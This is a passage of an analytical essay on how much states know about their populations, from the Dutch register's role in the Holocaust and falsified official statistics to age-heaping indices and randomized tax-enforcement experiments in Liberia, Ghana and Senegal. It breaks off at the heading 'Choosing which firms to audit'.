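The Germans deported 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands and murdered about 102,000 of them, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German educational website. Many historians partly blame the Dutch population register. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data*, citing Seltzer and Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), concludes that special registration systems built on the register "played an important role" in the capture of Jewish and Roma people. The historian J. C. H. Blom particularly emphasised the almost complete registration and the hard-to-forge identity cards.

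Croes (2006) disputes this explanation in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*. Tammes, who compared 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, also disputes it. The table shows some of these cases, with Croes's figures for Belgium and France.

| Country or region | Registration of Jews before deportation or murder | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
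| Bulgaria | Yes | 18% |
| France | Yes | 25% |
| Belgium | Yes | 40% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 73% |
| Kavala (Greece, under Bulgarian rule) | Yes | 92% |
| Romania | Partial or later | 50% |
| Latvia | Partial or later | 95% |
| Denmark | None | Under 10% |
| Three other areas without registration | None | 90–100% |

In much of eastern Europe, German units did not need a register to find Jews. They shot Jews in or near their home towns, often after local police or neighbours had pointed them out. Denmark had no register of its Jews, but they were also warned when the plan to arrest them leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat.

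The comparison is much weaker evidence about the Dutch register. Neighbours and local police could replace a list in a Latvian town, but the Germans in the Netherlands summoned people by post and needed their addresses. Even a large effect of registration could also go unnoticed among 21 cases that differ in so many other ways.

Croes and Tammes have better evidence from inside the Netherlands. Every municipality kept the same kind of cards and cooperated with the registration, yet survival ranged from 20 percent in the province of Drenthe to 56 percent in Zeeland, where officials had started making lists earliest. A factor that was the same everywhere cannot explain why Zeeland differed from Drenthe, but it could have lowered survival in both. Croes therefore goes too far in concluding that the almost complete registration cannot explain the low national rate. Tammes writes that the high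 Dutch death toll seems partly due to the registration.

The local differences suggest that enforcement mattered a lot. Across 47 municipalities, fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 Jews in hiding in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, although similar numbers had hidden in each country. A card with an old address was of little use for finding someone in hiding, so the Germans relied on informers, detectives and a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who hunted Jews for money.

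### Records that outlast governments

The Dutch clerks who recorded people's religion in 1850 could not have known who would read that information in 1941. Even if the Dutch government had promised in the 1930s never to misuse the registration cards, the promise would not have bound the German occupiers. Anyone deciding what a register should contain therefore has to consider what a much worse government could do with it.

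Destroying the information afterwards is also difficult. In April 1946 the authorities told municipalities to send in all cards marked "J" for destruction. Arolsen Archives, which documents Nazi persecution, reports that the central registration files were also completely destroyed. But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police, and about sixty years later Croes and Tammes used these copies to work out who had survived.

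In 1941 the occupiers needed people to come forward because tracing their descent would have taken clerks years. In March 1942 they asked mayors to search the cards for Jewish-sounding names and relatives of known Jews, which was also very slow work. Tammes does not know how many mayors did it. Record linkage could now do most of this work quickly on digital files, and the people concerned might never find out. Omitting religion from a register would protect people less than it once did, because a program could infer it from their names and relatives.

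### How counts go wrong from inside

Officials can also make a count inaccurate by inventing the figures. In Qing China many counties produced their annual population figures by adding a few people to the previous year's total. Ping-ti Ho's *Studies on the Population of China* (1959) describes how the Qianlong emperor reprimanded the officials responsible. In 1775 the recorded population jumped from about 221 million to about 265 million in a single year.

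Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, found similar habits in a northern Chinese city they call Meritown. Liu spent ten months there with the neighbourhood committees that organise volunteering. An event counted only if more than 15 people took part for more than 90 minutes, with photographs as proof. Most of the events happened, but few met this standard. Staff reused old pictures and asked passers-by, and sometimes Liu, to stand in the group photo. In 2021 one committee used an app to delete rubbish from a photograph instead of having volunteers clean it up.

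Their supervisors knew about this and needed the impressive totals as much as they did. When one official arrived to check on an event and found that the volunteers had already left, she told the staff to "fake something that is more convincing!"

boyd studied the 2020 US census, where a few workers also invented households to avoid knocking on doors. The Census Bureau throws out such records when it catches them, but it also changes honest ones on purpose. If a form lists a 3-year-old as the parent of a 37-year-old, staff reverse the relationship. If nobody in a household responds, they estimate who lives there, because leaving it blank would amount to counting nobody. The state of Utah sued over this practice after the 2000 census and lost in the Supreme Court. The bureau also smooths out ages, since many people round theirs to a number ending in 0 or 5, a habit that researchers use to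 measure how much a state knows.

Liu and boyd conclude that "all data are fake, but some are useful", a description that covers two very different practices. The Census Bureau makes some individual records less accurate so that the totals will be more accurate, and its critics can challenge the method in court. Meritown's staff made the totals less accurate and hid this from inspectors. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (Tang 2024) draws a more useful distinction between how well a state can collect information and how much its officials then distort it. Cheaper collection helps a state gather information but does little to stop officials from distorting it.

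How much an error matters also depends on what the ruler wants. An edited census can be excellent for dividing up seats in Congress but poor for finding a particular person. The occupiers of the Netherlands needed correct addresses for individuals, because an accurate count of a district's residents did not help police find them.

Machine learning could help inspectors spot a reused photograph or a forged signature, but a forged record does not always mean that the event was invented. In June 2021 provincial inspectors asked Meritown for sign-in sheets that the city had never required. Staff spent weeks forging sheets for the previous five years, including for events that had taken place. A program that caught every forged signature would have flagged those events too.

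## Statistical comparisons of early societies and modern states

Historians can trace what officials did with a particular register, but they cannot observe what would have happened in the country without it. Comparing many societies partly solves this problem, but researchers have to reduce each society to a few numbers.

### Grain and roots

The traditional explanation for the first states is that farming produced a surplus of food, which could feed officials and soldiers. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) argues that the type of crop mattered more than the amount. Cereals ripen together and farmers have to store them, so a tax collector who arrives after the harvest can carry away a family's food for the year. Cassava, which Scott's hill people grew, can stay in the ground. It rots soon after harvest, and roots and tubers are heavy to move because they are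 about 70 percent water.

Mayshar and colleagues' first test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,267 pre-industrial societies. A state might have forced its subjects to grow grain, so simply comparing grain growers with everyone else would be misleading. They therefore predicted who grew cereals from how much more food the local soil and climate could yield from cereals than from roots, which no ruler could change. Societies that grew cereals for this reason had considerably more complex hierarchies and, where the data exist, heavier taxes. Root growers had about as much hierarchy as people who did not farm, and productive land by itself made no difference.

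The Atlas mostly describes societies in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and it overrepresents isolated ones. So the study also follows 159 present-day countries through the last millennium, when ships carried new crops between the Americas and the rest of the world. Hierarchy increased where the new crops widened the advantage of cereals over roots. Another test uses radiocarbon-dated archaeological sites. The arrival of farming led to more remains of complex societies only where farming had probably started with cereals.

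The study's results are impressively consistent across all four data sets, but they do not show why cereals had this effect. Mayshar and colleagues accept that shared granaries may have needed managers, and that grain may have encouraged trade or given people something worth fighting over.

Even if the argument about taxation is right, the result is weak evidence that ignorance limited rulers, because grain is easier to seize than cassava as well as easier to see. A king who knew where every cassava plant grew would still have needed people to dig up the roots and get them to his distant soldiers within days, before they rotted.

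### Councils and uneven land

Ahmed and Stasavage came closer to testing the effect of rulers' ignorance by examining whether rulers shared power more often where harvests were hard for an outsider to judge, as their model implies. They used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a smaller set of societies that anthropologists chose to be reasonably independent of one another. For each society, they took nine neighbouring squares of land, each about nine kilometres across, calculated how many calories of crops a hectare could yield in each, and measured how much those yields varied.

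The main comparison covers 158 societies, of which 60 percent had a council. A society whose squares differed twice as much was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a council. The effect is modest, and the full model, including region and other geography, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

The estimate falls slightly when Ahmed and Stasavage adjust for which crops people grew. With the fullest set of crop controls, they can no longer rule out an effect of zero, partly because the sample shrinks to 126 societies. The result holds up better in another check, which uses the crops that crossed the oceans after 1500. Those crops made land more uneven in some places than in others, and councils were more common where this change was larger. Mountains and other permanent features cannot easily explain that pattern. Uneven land was also not associated with more trade, so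 the councils probably did not exist just to run markets.

In their tables, societies near a major river were 18 to 20 percentage points more likely to have a council, after adjusting for uneven land. The example of Egypt might lead us to expect the opposite. Most rivers do not flood like the Nile, so this result hardly refutes the theory, but it suggests caution about generalising from Egypt.

The political scientist Federica Carugati (2025) raises a more basic objection in a paper for a conference panel that reappraised this work. She points out that these studies count a society as democratic if it had a council, even if the council did not govern. A chief who summoned his brothers only to approve his decisions could count the same as one who needed an elected assembly's permission to raise taxes.

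If such mistakes were random, they would tend to hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. But the measure also counts purely local councils. Villages in rugged country may have run their own affairs because they were hard to reach, in which case the result would reflect distance rather than bargaining over hidden harvests. Carugati has assembled a new dataset of communities with collective governance, from the fourth millennium BCE to the twentieth century. It should be more useful for explaining why these communities governed themselves in different ways than why other communities did not govern themselves at all.

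### Rulers who did not need taxpayers

Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) have since tried a much fuller measure in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*. They studied 31 past polities, some at more than one date, for a total of 40 observations. They calculated an autocracy score for each observation from physical and written signs of who held power, such as whether the palace was more than five times the size of an ordinary house, whether decisions were made in a palace or a council hall, and whether there was an open plaza where a crowd could gather. They then compared the scores with other features of the societies, one feature at a time.

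| Feature | Share of variation in autocracy it accounts for | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacular rituals centred on the ruler | 59% | 39 |
| Revenue from outside the population | 54% | 40 |
| Officials who owe their posts to the ruler, not to merit | 53% | 31 |
| Inequality in goods and burials | 37% | 40 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 17% | 35 |
| Population | 11% | 40 |
| Time since farming began | 5% | 39 |

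Outside revenue includes income from royal estates, slave labour, mines and control of long-distance trade. Inside revenue comes from taxing the population's work, crops and markets. Rulers with more kinds of outside revenue tended to be more autocratic. Larger populations were only weakly associated with autocracy, and Europe was no more democratic on average than Asia or the Americas.

Feinman and colleagues call finance the strongest indicator of autocracy, although ritual fits slightly better. Their choice is somewhat defensible, because the ritual score is based on whether the ruler was the central figure in the ritual and claimed to be a god, which is close to measuring autocracy itself. But the finance score has a milder version of the same problem. A society without a ruler cannot have royal estates or a mine that the ruler controls, so some of the correlation comes from how the score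 is defined. The causation could also run the other way, since a king who has already crushed his council can more easily take over the mines.

### Ignorance or dependence

Feinman and colleagues interpret the result in terms of bargaining. Rulers who lived on outside revenue needed little from the population, so they had little reason to share power with it. On this view, other rulers were limited mainly by their dependence on taxpayers rather than by how little they knew about them. Using machine learning to learn more about taxpayers would not remove that limit, because a ruler who knew everything about them would still need them to keep working and paying.

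The two explanations mostly predict the same thing. A mine's output is easy to watch because it leaves through a few gates, and a ruler who lives on it needs only the miners. A ruler who lives on ten thousand small farms depends on that many families, and their output is hard to watch. To choose between the explanations, we need cases where a ruler could see what people produced but still depended on them.

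In ancient Egypt, harvests were easy to estimate. The pharaohs taxed their own farmers but shared very little power, so their dependence on taxpayers did not protect those taxpayers. In modern democracies, tax offices already know most people's wages, but ministers still have to win elections.

The difference between early societies and modern states seems to be what taxpayers could withhold. An Egyptian farmer could not easily hide his crop or leave. Modern workers cannot hide their wages either, but they can strike, emigrate, sue the government or vote it out. Better information removes only the bargaining power that comes from hiding things, but some groups have little other bargaining power.

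Colonial Mexico provides a better test than comparing whole civilisations, because a new technology there made production more visible in some districts than in others. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) uses this difference to test whether rulers who can see more of what is produced rely less on local elites. In the sixteenth century, refiners began extracting silver with mercury, a method called the patio process. The Spanish Crown had a monopoly on mercury, so its officials could estimate a mine's silver output from its mercury purchases.

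After this, the Crown replaced intermediaries with its own officials faster in mining districts than elsewhere. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* also finds that the Crown invested more in gathering information there over the long term. This is because a ruler can use a census to check on his own officials, but gets little benefit from one when he governs through a local lord. One improvement in information can therefore lead to several more.

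The patio process also made poorer ores worth refining, so mining districts became richer as well as easier for the Crown to monitor. This weakens the evidence, because a king would want direct control of a richer district anyway. It is still some of the best evidence that rulers depended on intermediaries partly because they lacked information. It does not show that ordinary people in the mining districts lost bargaining power, since the Crown took this power from local elites who may never have shared it.

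### What people say their age is

Comparing modern states requires a measure of how much each state knows. One method looks at how often people's ages are rounded in a census. In Georgia's part of the 1850 US census, the group aged 30 was four times as large as the groups aged 29 or 31, according to *How can population pyramids be used to explore the past?* (2018), because people who did not know their age gave a round number or the census-taker guessed one.

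Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, measure this with an index that the demographer Robert Myers invented in 1940. If everyone gave their true age, about 10 percent of ages would end in each digit. Suppose that in some country 22 percent end in 0, 18 percent end in 5, and 7.5 percent end in each of the other eight digits. Two digits are then too common, by 12 and 8 points, and eight are too rare, by 2.5 points each. The index is half the sum of these gaps:

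(12 + 8 + 8 × 2.5) / 2 = 20

At least 20 percent of the people in this country must have given the wrong age. The index ranges from 0 to 90, and reaches 90 if every reported age ends in the same digit. Even when everyone reports their age correctly, a population has slightly more people aged 60 than 69, because some die in between. Myers corrected for this by doing the count ten times, starting one year later each time, and combining the results.

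Lee and Zhang calculated 250 scores for 84 countries, including 0.15 for Switzerland's 2000 census and 22 for Sierra Leone's in 2004. They interpret the index as a measure of how often people deal with the state, since people learn their exact age largely because officials ask for it when they enrol in school, marry or vote. Scores were much lower in countries where parents registered more of their children's births (a correlation of −0.72 across 49 countries), and adjusting for national income hardly changed this relationship. The index also helped to predict the outbreak of civil war, even after they adjusted for economic conditions.

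A good score does not show that a country is well governed. In 1991, three years before the genocide, Rwanda had one of the best scores in the data relative to its income.

Scholars disagree about what the index measures. Political scientists mostly treat it as a sign of a capable state, economic historians as a sign that people can count, and social historians as a sign of how much people in a culture care about exact ages. *Rethinking age heaping* (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, 2022) compared these explanations using Italian censuses and a similar index, on which 100 means no preference for ages ending in 0 or 5.

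Schooling explained little of the variation in scores among Italian provinces in 1871. If literacy had been the only factor, the scores would have ranged from 137 to 154, but they ranged from 105 to 230. Illiterate country women in the north gave their ages about as accurately as literate city men in the south. Southerners could also handle numbers, since even the poorest people in Naples regularly bet on a lottery with numbers from 1 to 90.

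The way the state asked for people's ages greatly affected how accurately they were recorded. For the 1901 census, Italy's central government raised the budget by over 40 percent, asked for the month and year of birth, and told local census workers to check suspicious answers against birth records. Rounding of ages fell sharply in the south, even among people who had been adults at the previous census in 1881. There was also almost no rounding in the ages of Italians who sailed to New York between 1898 and 1912, as recorded on the passenger lists that ships' clerks prepared for immigration officials. Yet the ages recorded for roughly the same people in the 1910 US census were heavily rounded.

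So far this supports Lee and Zhang, since capable states ask carefully. But A'Hearn and colleagues also found that accurate-looking ages could be false. In southern Italy, rounding was far more common among widows than among married women, probably because husbands filled in the forms and chose ages for their wives that were a respectable distance from their own. A husband who knew he was 43 might put his wife down as 39, which looks precise but could be wrong by years.

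Culture also affects how accurately people report their ages. Chinese censuses from 1953 to 1982 recorded ages very accurately, even for illiterate villagers, apparently because people remember the zodiac animal of their birth year. Lee and Zhang treated China's excellent score in 1982 as a sign of exceptional state presence, but the zodiac may explain part of that score.

Rosenzweig, in *Age is measured with systematic measurement error in developing country surveys*, found the same rounding in surveys that political scientists use, and it varied with people's own characteristics, so lazy census-takers are not the only cause. The index seems a reasonable guide to large differences between countries, but small differences are hard to interpret. It will probably become less reliable as statistical offices use software to fill in missing answers, because a program can produce a smooth set of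 ages without anyone finding out how old a particular person is.

### Information and tax revenue

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2019), in *The Lay of the Land*, avoid the problem of ages by recording whether each of 85 states since 1789 had a regular census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register and a statistical agency. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine these records. The method estimates how much each institution reveals about a state's underlying information capacity, much as a hard exam question reveals more about a strong pupil than one that everybody gets right.

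Researchers found that capacity rose when states gave more people the vote, but not when political competition increased. A government that answers to more people may have to provide more for them, which requires knowing who they are.

The best cross-country evidence on whether information brings in more tax comes from *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023), which compared Lee and Zhang's index with tax revenue in the decades from 1980 to 2010. Each decade usually had data for 40 to 60 countries. A country whose index was one standard deviation better collected about 3.1 percent of GDP more in tax. The relationship remained after adjusting for income per person, democracy, population density and terrain.

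About 2.1 of the 3.1 points came from indirect taxes, such as those on sales and imports, and only 1.0 from direct taxes on income, profits and property. Personal income tax, which requires the most knowledge of individuals, had no clear relationship with the index. Vom Hau and colleagues suggest that this tax is too small in most developing countries for a relationship to show. The index may also partly reflect general competence, which helps a government collect every kind of tax whether or not it knows much about the taxpayer. The comparison does not establish whether better information or higher revenue came first, because a state with more money can also afford a better census.

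In the 1830s, Chile's first property register contained only about 12,000 rural properties, and its census covered about half of its administrative units. Over the next decades the state opened a statistics office, sent inspectors around the provinces and assessed more than 43,000 properties. Internal taxes, which at first brought in a tiny amount from monopolies on tobacco, playing cards and salt, grew almost fortyfold between 1840 and 1875. A new register in 1874 included urban property for the first time, and in 1878 the government began to tax it.

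Argentina's National Statistics Office opened in 1864 with a director, three officials and a concierge, and cost 0.4 percent of its ministry's budget. A state did not need to be rich to pay for such a small office, so higher tax revenue need not have come first. Officials used the office's trade figures to set import duties, and later used monthly production figures to judge how heavily they could tax alcohol. National tax revenue rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1864 to 7 percent by the end of the century.

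But Argentina did this while knowing fairly little about its citizens. Its age index was still 17.8 in 1895, not much better than Sierra Leone's in 2004. An official can tax a distillery or a shipload of cloth without knowing how old anyone is, so these cases support a narrower claim than the one about knowing the population. They suggest that a state can start collecting a tax once it has the particular facts that tax requires.

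Information capacity grew in both countries partly because landowners came to support the collection of statistics, unlike the French landowners who took control of property valuation in 1821. Chile's large landowners at first feared that figures on farm output would lead to higher taxes. By the late 1860s they wanted the figures, because better information about harvests would make prices more predictable.

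By 1883, Chile's taxes on urban property, inheritance and income together formed the state's third-largest source of revenue. Then a boom in nitrates, a mineral used in fertiliser, gave the government an easier source of money, and it abolished all three taxes. The government still had the registers and trained staff, but it no longer depended on these taxpayers, so it had no reason to use what it knew about them.

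*The Limits of Information Capacity* found that Napoleon's cadastre brought France little or no extra revenue either. Information seems to make new taxes possible, but whether a government collects them depends on what other revenue it could raise and whom the taxes would offend.

### Which came first, consent or the land register

If information strengthens the state, the effect could depend on whether the country already has a parliament. Stasavage's *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* argues that this matters more than anything else. Rulers in western Europe had such weak administrations that for centuries they needed assemblies to raise money. By the time they had capable officials, the assemblies were too well established to remove, so the officials served both rulers and assemblies. In China and Iraq the bureaucracy came first, so rulers never needed an assembly's consent to raise money.

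The political scientists Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya recommend nearly the reverse order in *State First, Then Democracy* (2017). They measured how many years of experience each country had with a cadastre, giving more weight to better ones. Countries that already had a cadastre when they became democratic provided better public goods afterwards, according to a summary in *State capacity*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet. One plausible reason is that people pay more willingly for schools and roads when they know their neighbours cannot dodge the tax. Another is that voters with property may keep a cadastre from being useful if it is introduced after they gain power, much as French landowners did.

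Stasavage tries to explain whether democracy survives, while D'Arcy and Nistotskaya try to explain how well it governs. Both claims could easily be right, in which case a new country would have to choose between improving its democracy's chances of survival and improving how well it governs.

According to vom Hau and colleagues, D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's data cover 78 countries chosen for their relatively durable experience of democracy. The data therefore leave out states such as Ming China, which had excellent fish-scale maps but did not become a democracy, and which might have counted against the theory. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten countries build a cadastre first, and four of them become lasting democracies and govern well. Another ten do not build one first, and eight of them become lasting democracies but govern less well. Someone who compared only the twelve democracies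 would conclude that the cadastre should come first, and would miss the six countries where the state became strong and democracy did not follow.

Stasavage's argument, by contrast, includes the failures but relies on a handful of very large cases, and western Europe differed from China and Iraq in much more than the order of events. It is also a little hard to reconcile with his work with Ahmed, which implies that councils should weaken once rulers can see what people produce. Both can be right only if Europe's parliaments had gained another source of power, such as control over budgets and armies, by the time the officials arrived. That would be mildly reassuring for established democracies that adopt machine learning now, since their legislatures do not owe their power to knowing what people produce. A country whose legislature is weak or new has less protection, and the European assemblies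 had centuries to entrench themselves before they faced a well-informed state.

### Checking official growth figures from space

All these comparisons depend on official statistics, which some governments falsify. The economist Luis Martínez tested for this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) by comparing countries' reported economic growth with satellite images of their lights at night. Lights tend to increase as an economy grows, and a government cannot easily fake them.

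Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, the same increase in night-time lights went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 4 percent would become 5.4 percent in the official figures. Lying is a more likely explanation than a difference in how much brighter their economies get as they grow. The gap was largest for the parts of GDP that rest on the government's own information, such as investment and public spending, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

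The lights don't show who is lying to whom. A dictator may know the true figure and publish a better one to mislead investors and citizens. Or provincial officials may inflate their results to win promotion, as the neighbourhood committees in Meritown did with their volunteers, and the dictator may believe them. Cheap satellite data would help him much more in the second case, because he could compare each province's reports with its lights without asking anyone who works there. His critics can check his own figures the same way, since the images Martínez used are public.

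## Experiments that gave tax officials better information

Countries whose officials know a lot about taxpayers differ from other countries in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much revenue the knowledge itself brings in. A tax office can measure this by choosing at random which taxpayers to learn more about, or which of its officials get a new tool, and comparing them with the rest. Economists have run several such experiments with tax offices. Most changed only one or two of the five steps in taxing someone (collecting facts, linking them to a person, interpreting them, verifying them and acting on them), which helps to show at which steps a lack of information was the obstacle.

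### Income that somebody else reports

Economists often treat tax evasion as a gamble, following a 1972 model by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. People who hide income keep the tax if nobody notices, and otherwise pay the tax plus a penalty. If p is the chance of getting caught and the penalty is a share s of the tax, then paying is cheaper on average when

p(1 + s) > 1

If people caught cheating must pay the tax plus a penalty of half that amount, cheating loses money on average only when the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. Tax offices audit only a small fraction of people each year, so if audits were the only way to get caught, most people would gain by cheating.

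Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied why most Danes pay their taxes. Denmark's tax office drew a sample of more than 40,000 people and thoroughly audited half of them, chosen at random. People had evaded tax on well under 1 percent of the income reported by an employer, bank or other third party, but on around 40 percent of the income that only they reported. Third parties report about 95 percent of Danish income, so the overall rate of evasion was low. The next year, the office sent some people letters threatening an audit. Recipients declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on third-party income, because people were already declaring almost all of it.

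This experiment tested verification. When the tax office already has a copy of a payslip, p, the chance of being caught, is close to 1 for anyone who understates their wages, so an ordinary penalty is enough to deter them.

An employer and a worker could still agree to report a lower wage and share the savings. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that this gets harder as firms grow, because any one employee can reveal the scheme. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of revealing it each year, perhaps after a quarrel. A firm with 5 employees then has about a 5 percent chance of exposure, and a firm with 200 has about an 87 percent chance.

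Value added tax (VAT) uses a similar conflict of interest between firms. A bakery can deduct the tax it paid on flour, so it wants a receipt from the mill, and the receipt makes it risky for the mill to hide the sale. But the person who buys the bread has nothing to deduct and usually doesn't care about a receipt. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) used two experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean firms to test whether these paper trails reduce tax evasion.

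In the first experiment, the tax office wrote to a random group of firms to warn them that it was monitoring them. The firms then paid more VAT, mainly on sales to consumers. Their payments changed much less on sales that another firm's records already covered. In the second experiment, the office told randomly chosen firms that it was about to audit them. Their suppliers also started paying more tax, but their customers did not. Suppliers had reason to worry because an auditor who checked a customer's books would find records of what the supplier had sold.

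Third-party reporting works less well when it covers a firm's revenue but not its costs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied Ecuadorian firms whose declared revenue was lower than other records implied. When the tax office pointed this out, firms that amended their returns raised their reported revenue to match. They also raised their reported costs, which the office could not easily check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so they owed very little more tax.

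### Names, photographs and threats in Liberia

The tax offices in these studies already knew who most of their taxpayers were. But in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, only about 5 percent of taxable properties were on the register, some with addresses as vague as "18th Street". In 2014 the tax authority sent workers door to door in one part of the city to photograph each property and record its owner. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe 2025) uses the new database to test what happens when owners learn that the state has identified them.

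The sample was 571 properties belonging to 464 people. The authority delivered the notices in 2017, after a delay caused by Ebola. One group got a generic letter addressed to "Dear Property Owners", with instructions for paying. A second group's letter added the owner's name and a photograph of the property, a third group's added the legal penalties for not paying, and a fourth group's added all three.

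About 2 percent of the people who got the generic letter paid, compared with over 8 percent of those whose letter combined the name, photograph and penalties. Neither the photograph nor the penalties had a detectable effect alone. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the groups were small, with 2 percent amounting to only about two people. But the higher rate of payment lasted into the fourth year, and the project paid for itself within a year.

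To explain this, Okunogbe adds to the standard model the chance, q, that the state will actually enforce the penalty on someone it has caught. Paying is now cheaper when

pq(1 + s) > 1

If an owner thinks there is no penalty, s is zero and the condition cannot hold, even if the owner is certain that the state knows about the house. If an owner knows the penalty but sees only a one-in-ten chance that the state knows about the house, the condition holds only when the penalty is more than nine times the tax. So it makes sense that neither piece of information worked alone.

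The formula also helps explain why over 90 percent of owners still did not pay. A year's delay in Liberia adds at most about 40 percent to the bill in penalties and interest, so even for an owner who is sure the authority has identified them, paying saves money only if q is above 71 percent. In practice q was much lower. The authority needed a court ruling to seize a property, and for most owners enforcement meant more letters, a visit, or at worst a notice on the wall for 72 hours. Some owners may also have lacked the money. The average residential tax was $70 a year, about three-quarters of a month's income per person, and a first bill usually covered five years.

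A second experiment was meant to raise q. The authority looked for 1,382 properties whose owners had once paid but then stopped, and found only 728. It left out owners who had started paying again and wrote to the remaining 529.

All 529 letters included the owner's name, a photograph and the penalties. A randomly chosen group also included a warning that the property was in the next batch for enforcement. The warning raised the share of owners who paid from about 21 percent to 28 percent, although a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The effect was gone the following year. Okunogbe found no sign that the authority had done much to follow up on the threat, so owners had little reason to keep believing it.

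The new register improved linking, and the warnings changed whether owners believed the state would act. Linking collected little money without a believable threat. Okunogbe cites a starker case from Pakistan, where at the time the state recovered less than 2 percent of the sums its auditors detected, and much of the rest got stuck in the courts. The *taille* in seventeenth-century France may have gone unpaid because the state didn't know what people owed or because it couldn't make them pay, but in Pakistan the auditors had already worked out what people owed.

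Governments and donors often invest in information anyway. A database is easier to set up than a working court, and it offends fewer people. By Okunogbe's count, 78 percent of the countries with a World Bank tax project between 2010 and 2022 had one that included digitisation.

### What Ghana's collectors did with their spare time

Better information can also help enforcement by saving officials time. For *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022), Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues surveyed all 216 local governments in Ghana and found that the average one delivered only 43 percent of its property tax bills. Owners paid about 30 percent of the bills that arrived. Only 27 percent of properties had a number on a named street, so collectors spent much of their time looking for houses.

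In one local government, researchers gave a random group of tax collectors a tablet with a map showing the location of each property. The other collectors had similar stacks of bills but no tablet. By the end of the campaign, collectors with tablets had delivered 27 percent more bills and brought in 103 percent more revenue than those without.

Deliveries of tax bills rose by 27 percent and revenue by 103 percent, so revenue per delivered bill rose by about 60 percent (2.03/1.27 = 1.60). The tablet contained no information about who could afford to pay, and taxpayers in the two groups had similar views of the government and its ability to enforce the tax.

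Dzansi and colleagues attribute this to how collectors with tablets used the time they saved. These collectors visited owners more often and stayed longer, and so learned who had a steady income, who had cash on hand and who understood the tax. They then went back to the people most likely to pay. Collectors without tablets were still looking for houses and had little time to learn any of this.

A model of how collectors divide their time supports this account. It predicts a 77 percent increase in revenue, most of the actual increase. If collectors with tablets had divided their time as before, it predicts an increase of only 46 percent. The tablet directly improved linking, but much of the gain came from collectors doing more interpreting and acting.

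The tablets did not make collectors more honest, and if anything, bribes increased in the areas that had them. Collectors with and without tablets reported similar supervision, so those with tablets may not have felt more closely watched. A collector who knows which households have cash can use that knowledge to ask for a bribe as well as a tax payment, though the experiment does not prove that this happened.

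The result in Ghana resembles the two-level model of the king and his governors, in which governors gain when they learn more about their farmers but the king does not. The tax office received more money, but its collectors kept the new knowledge of households in their heads. A system that sent each payment and visit straight to the head office might have had a different effect on bribes.

### Valuing houses in Dakar

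Senegal's tax administration tried using a statistical formula instead of officials to estimate a property's annual rental value, on which property tax is based. This value is hard to establish because most leases are informal and few sales are recorded. Officials had always estimated it on the spot. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared the officials' estimates with the formula's.

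The experiment covered about 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials valued each property by asking occupants about the rent and using their own judgment. In the other half, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the quality of the doors, and a program calculated a value from these and the building's size. The researchers also tested a simpler formula that used only location, floor area and the number of floors, none of which the officials had entered.

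To build the formulas, the researchers paid licensed assessors to value 4,916 properties. A program then found the weights that best reproduced the assessors' figures. The final comparison used 2,289 properties that had an assessor's value.

The formula that used officials' entries had an average error 45 percent smaller than that of the officials' own estimates, and the simpler formula's error was 56 percent smaller. The table shows how this affected the tax on cheap and expensive properties, as a percentage of annual rental value.

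| How the state set the value | Cheapest fifth | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate the law intends | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgment | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula with location and size only | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Under the officials' estimates, owners of the most expensive properties faced a lower tax rate than owners of the cheapest. The errors also depended a lot on which official visited. Differences between officials accounted for 34 percent of the variation in errors when officials made the estimates, compared with 9 percent when they only entered property features into the program.

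Bribery does not seem to be the main reason officials undervalued expensive houses. When researchers showed them photographs of properties, with no owner present and nothing to gain, the officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they had in the field. Most of them were temporary workers with four days' training who did not know what a villa was worth. Officials also valued the same property 31 percent lower if they heard that the owner was retired.

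Officials made mistakes even in describing a building, especially when choosing among six types of cladding. This helps explain why the simpler formula did better in practice, although it was slightly less accurate in the original calculations.

The formulas tended to overvalue the cheapest properties, which hurt poorer owners. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about this could keep officials' judgment for the bottom fifth and use the simpler formula for everyone else. The researchers measured accuracy against professional assessors' opinions because there were too few recorded sales to use instead. Formulas built from owners' and tenants' survey answers were less accurate, but still better than the officials' estimates.

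This experiment improved how officials interpreted information. The simpler formula raised owners' total tax bill by 68 percent, but a different agency had to deliver the bills and collect the money, in a city where only about 9 percent of owners complied.

### Choosing which firms to audit

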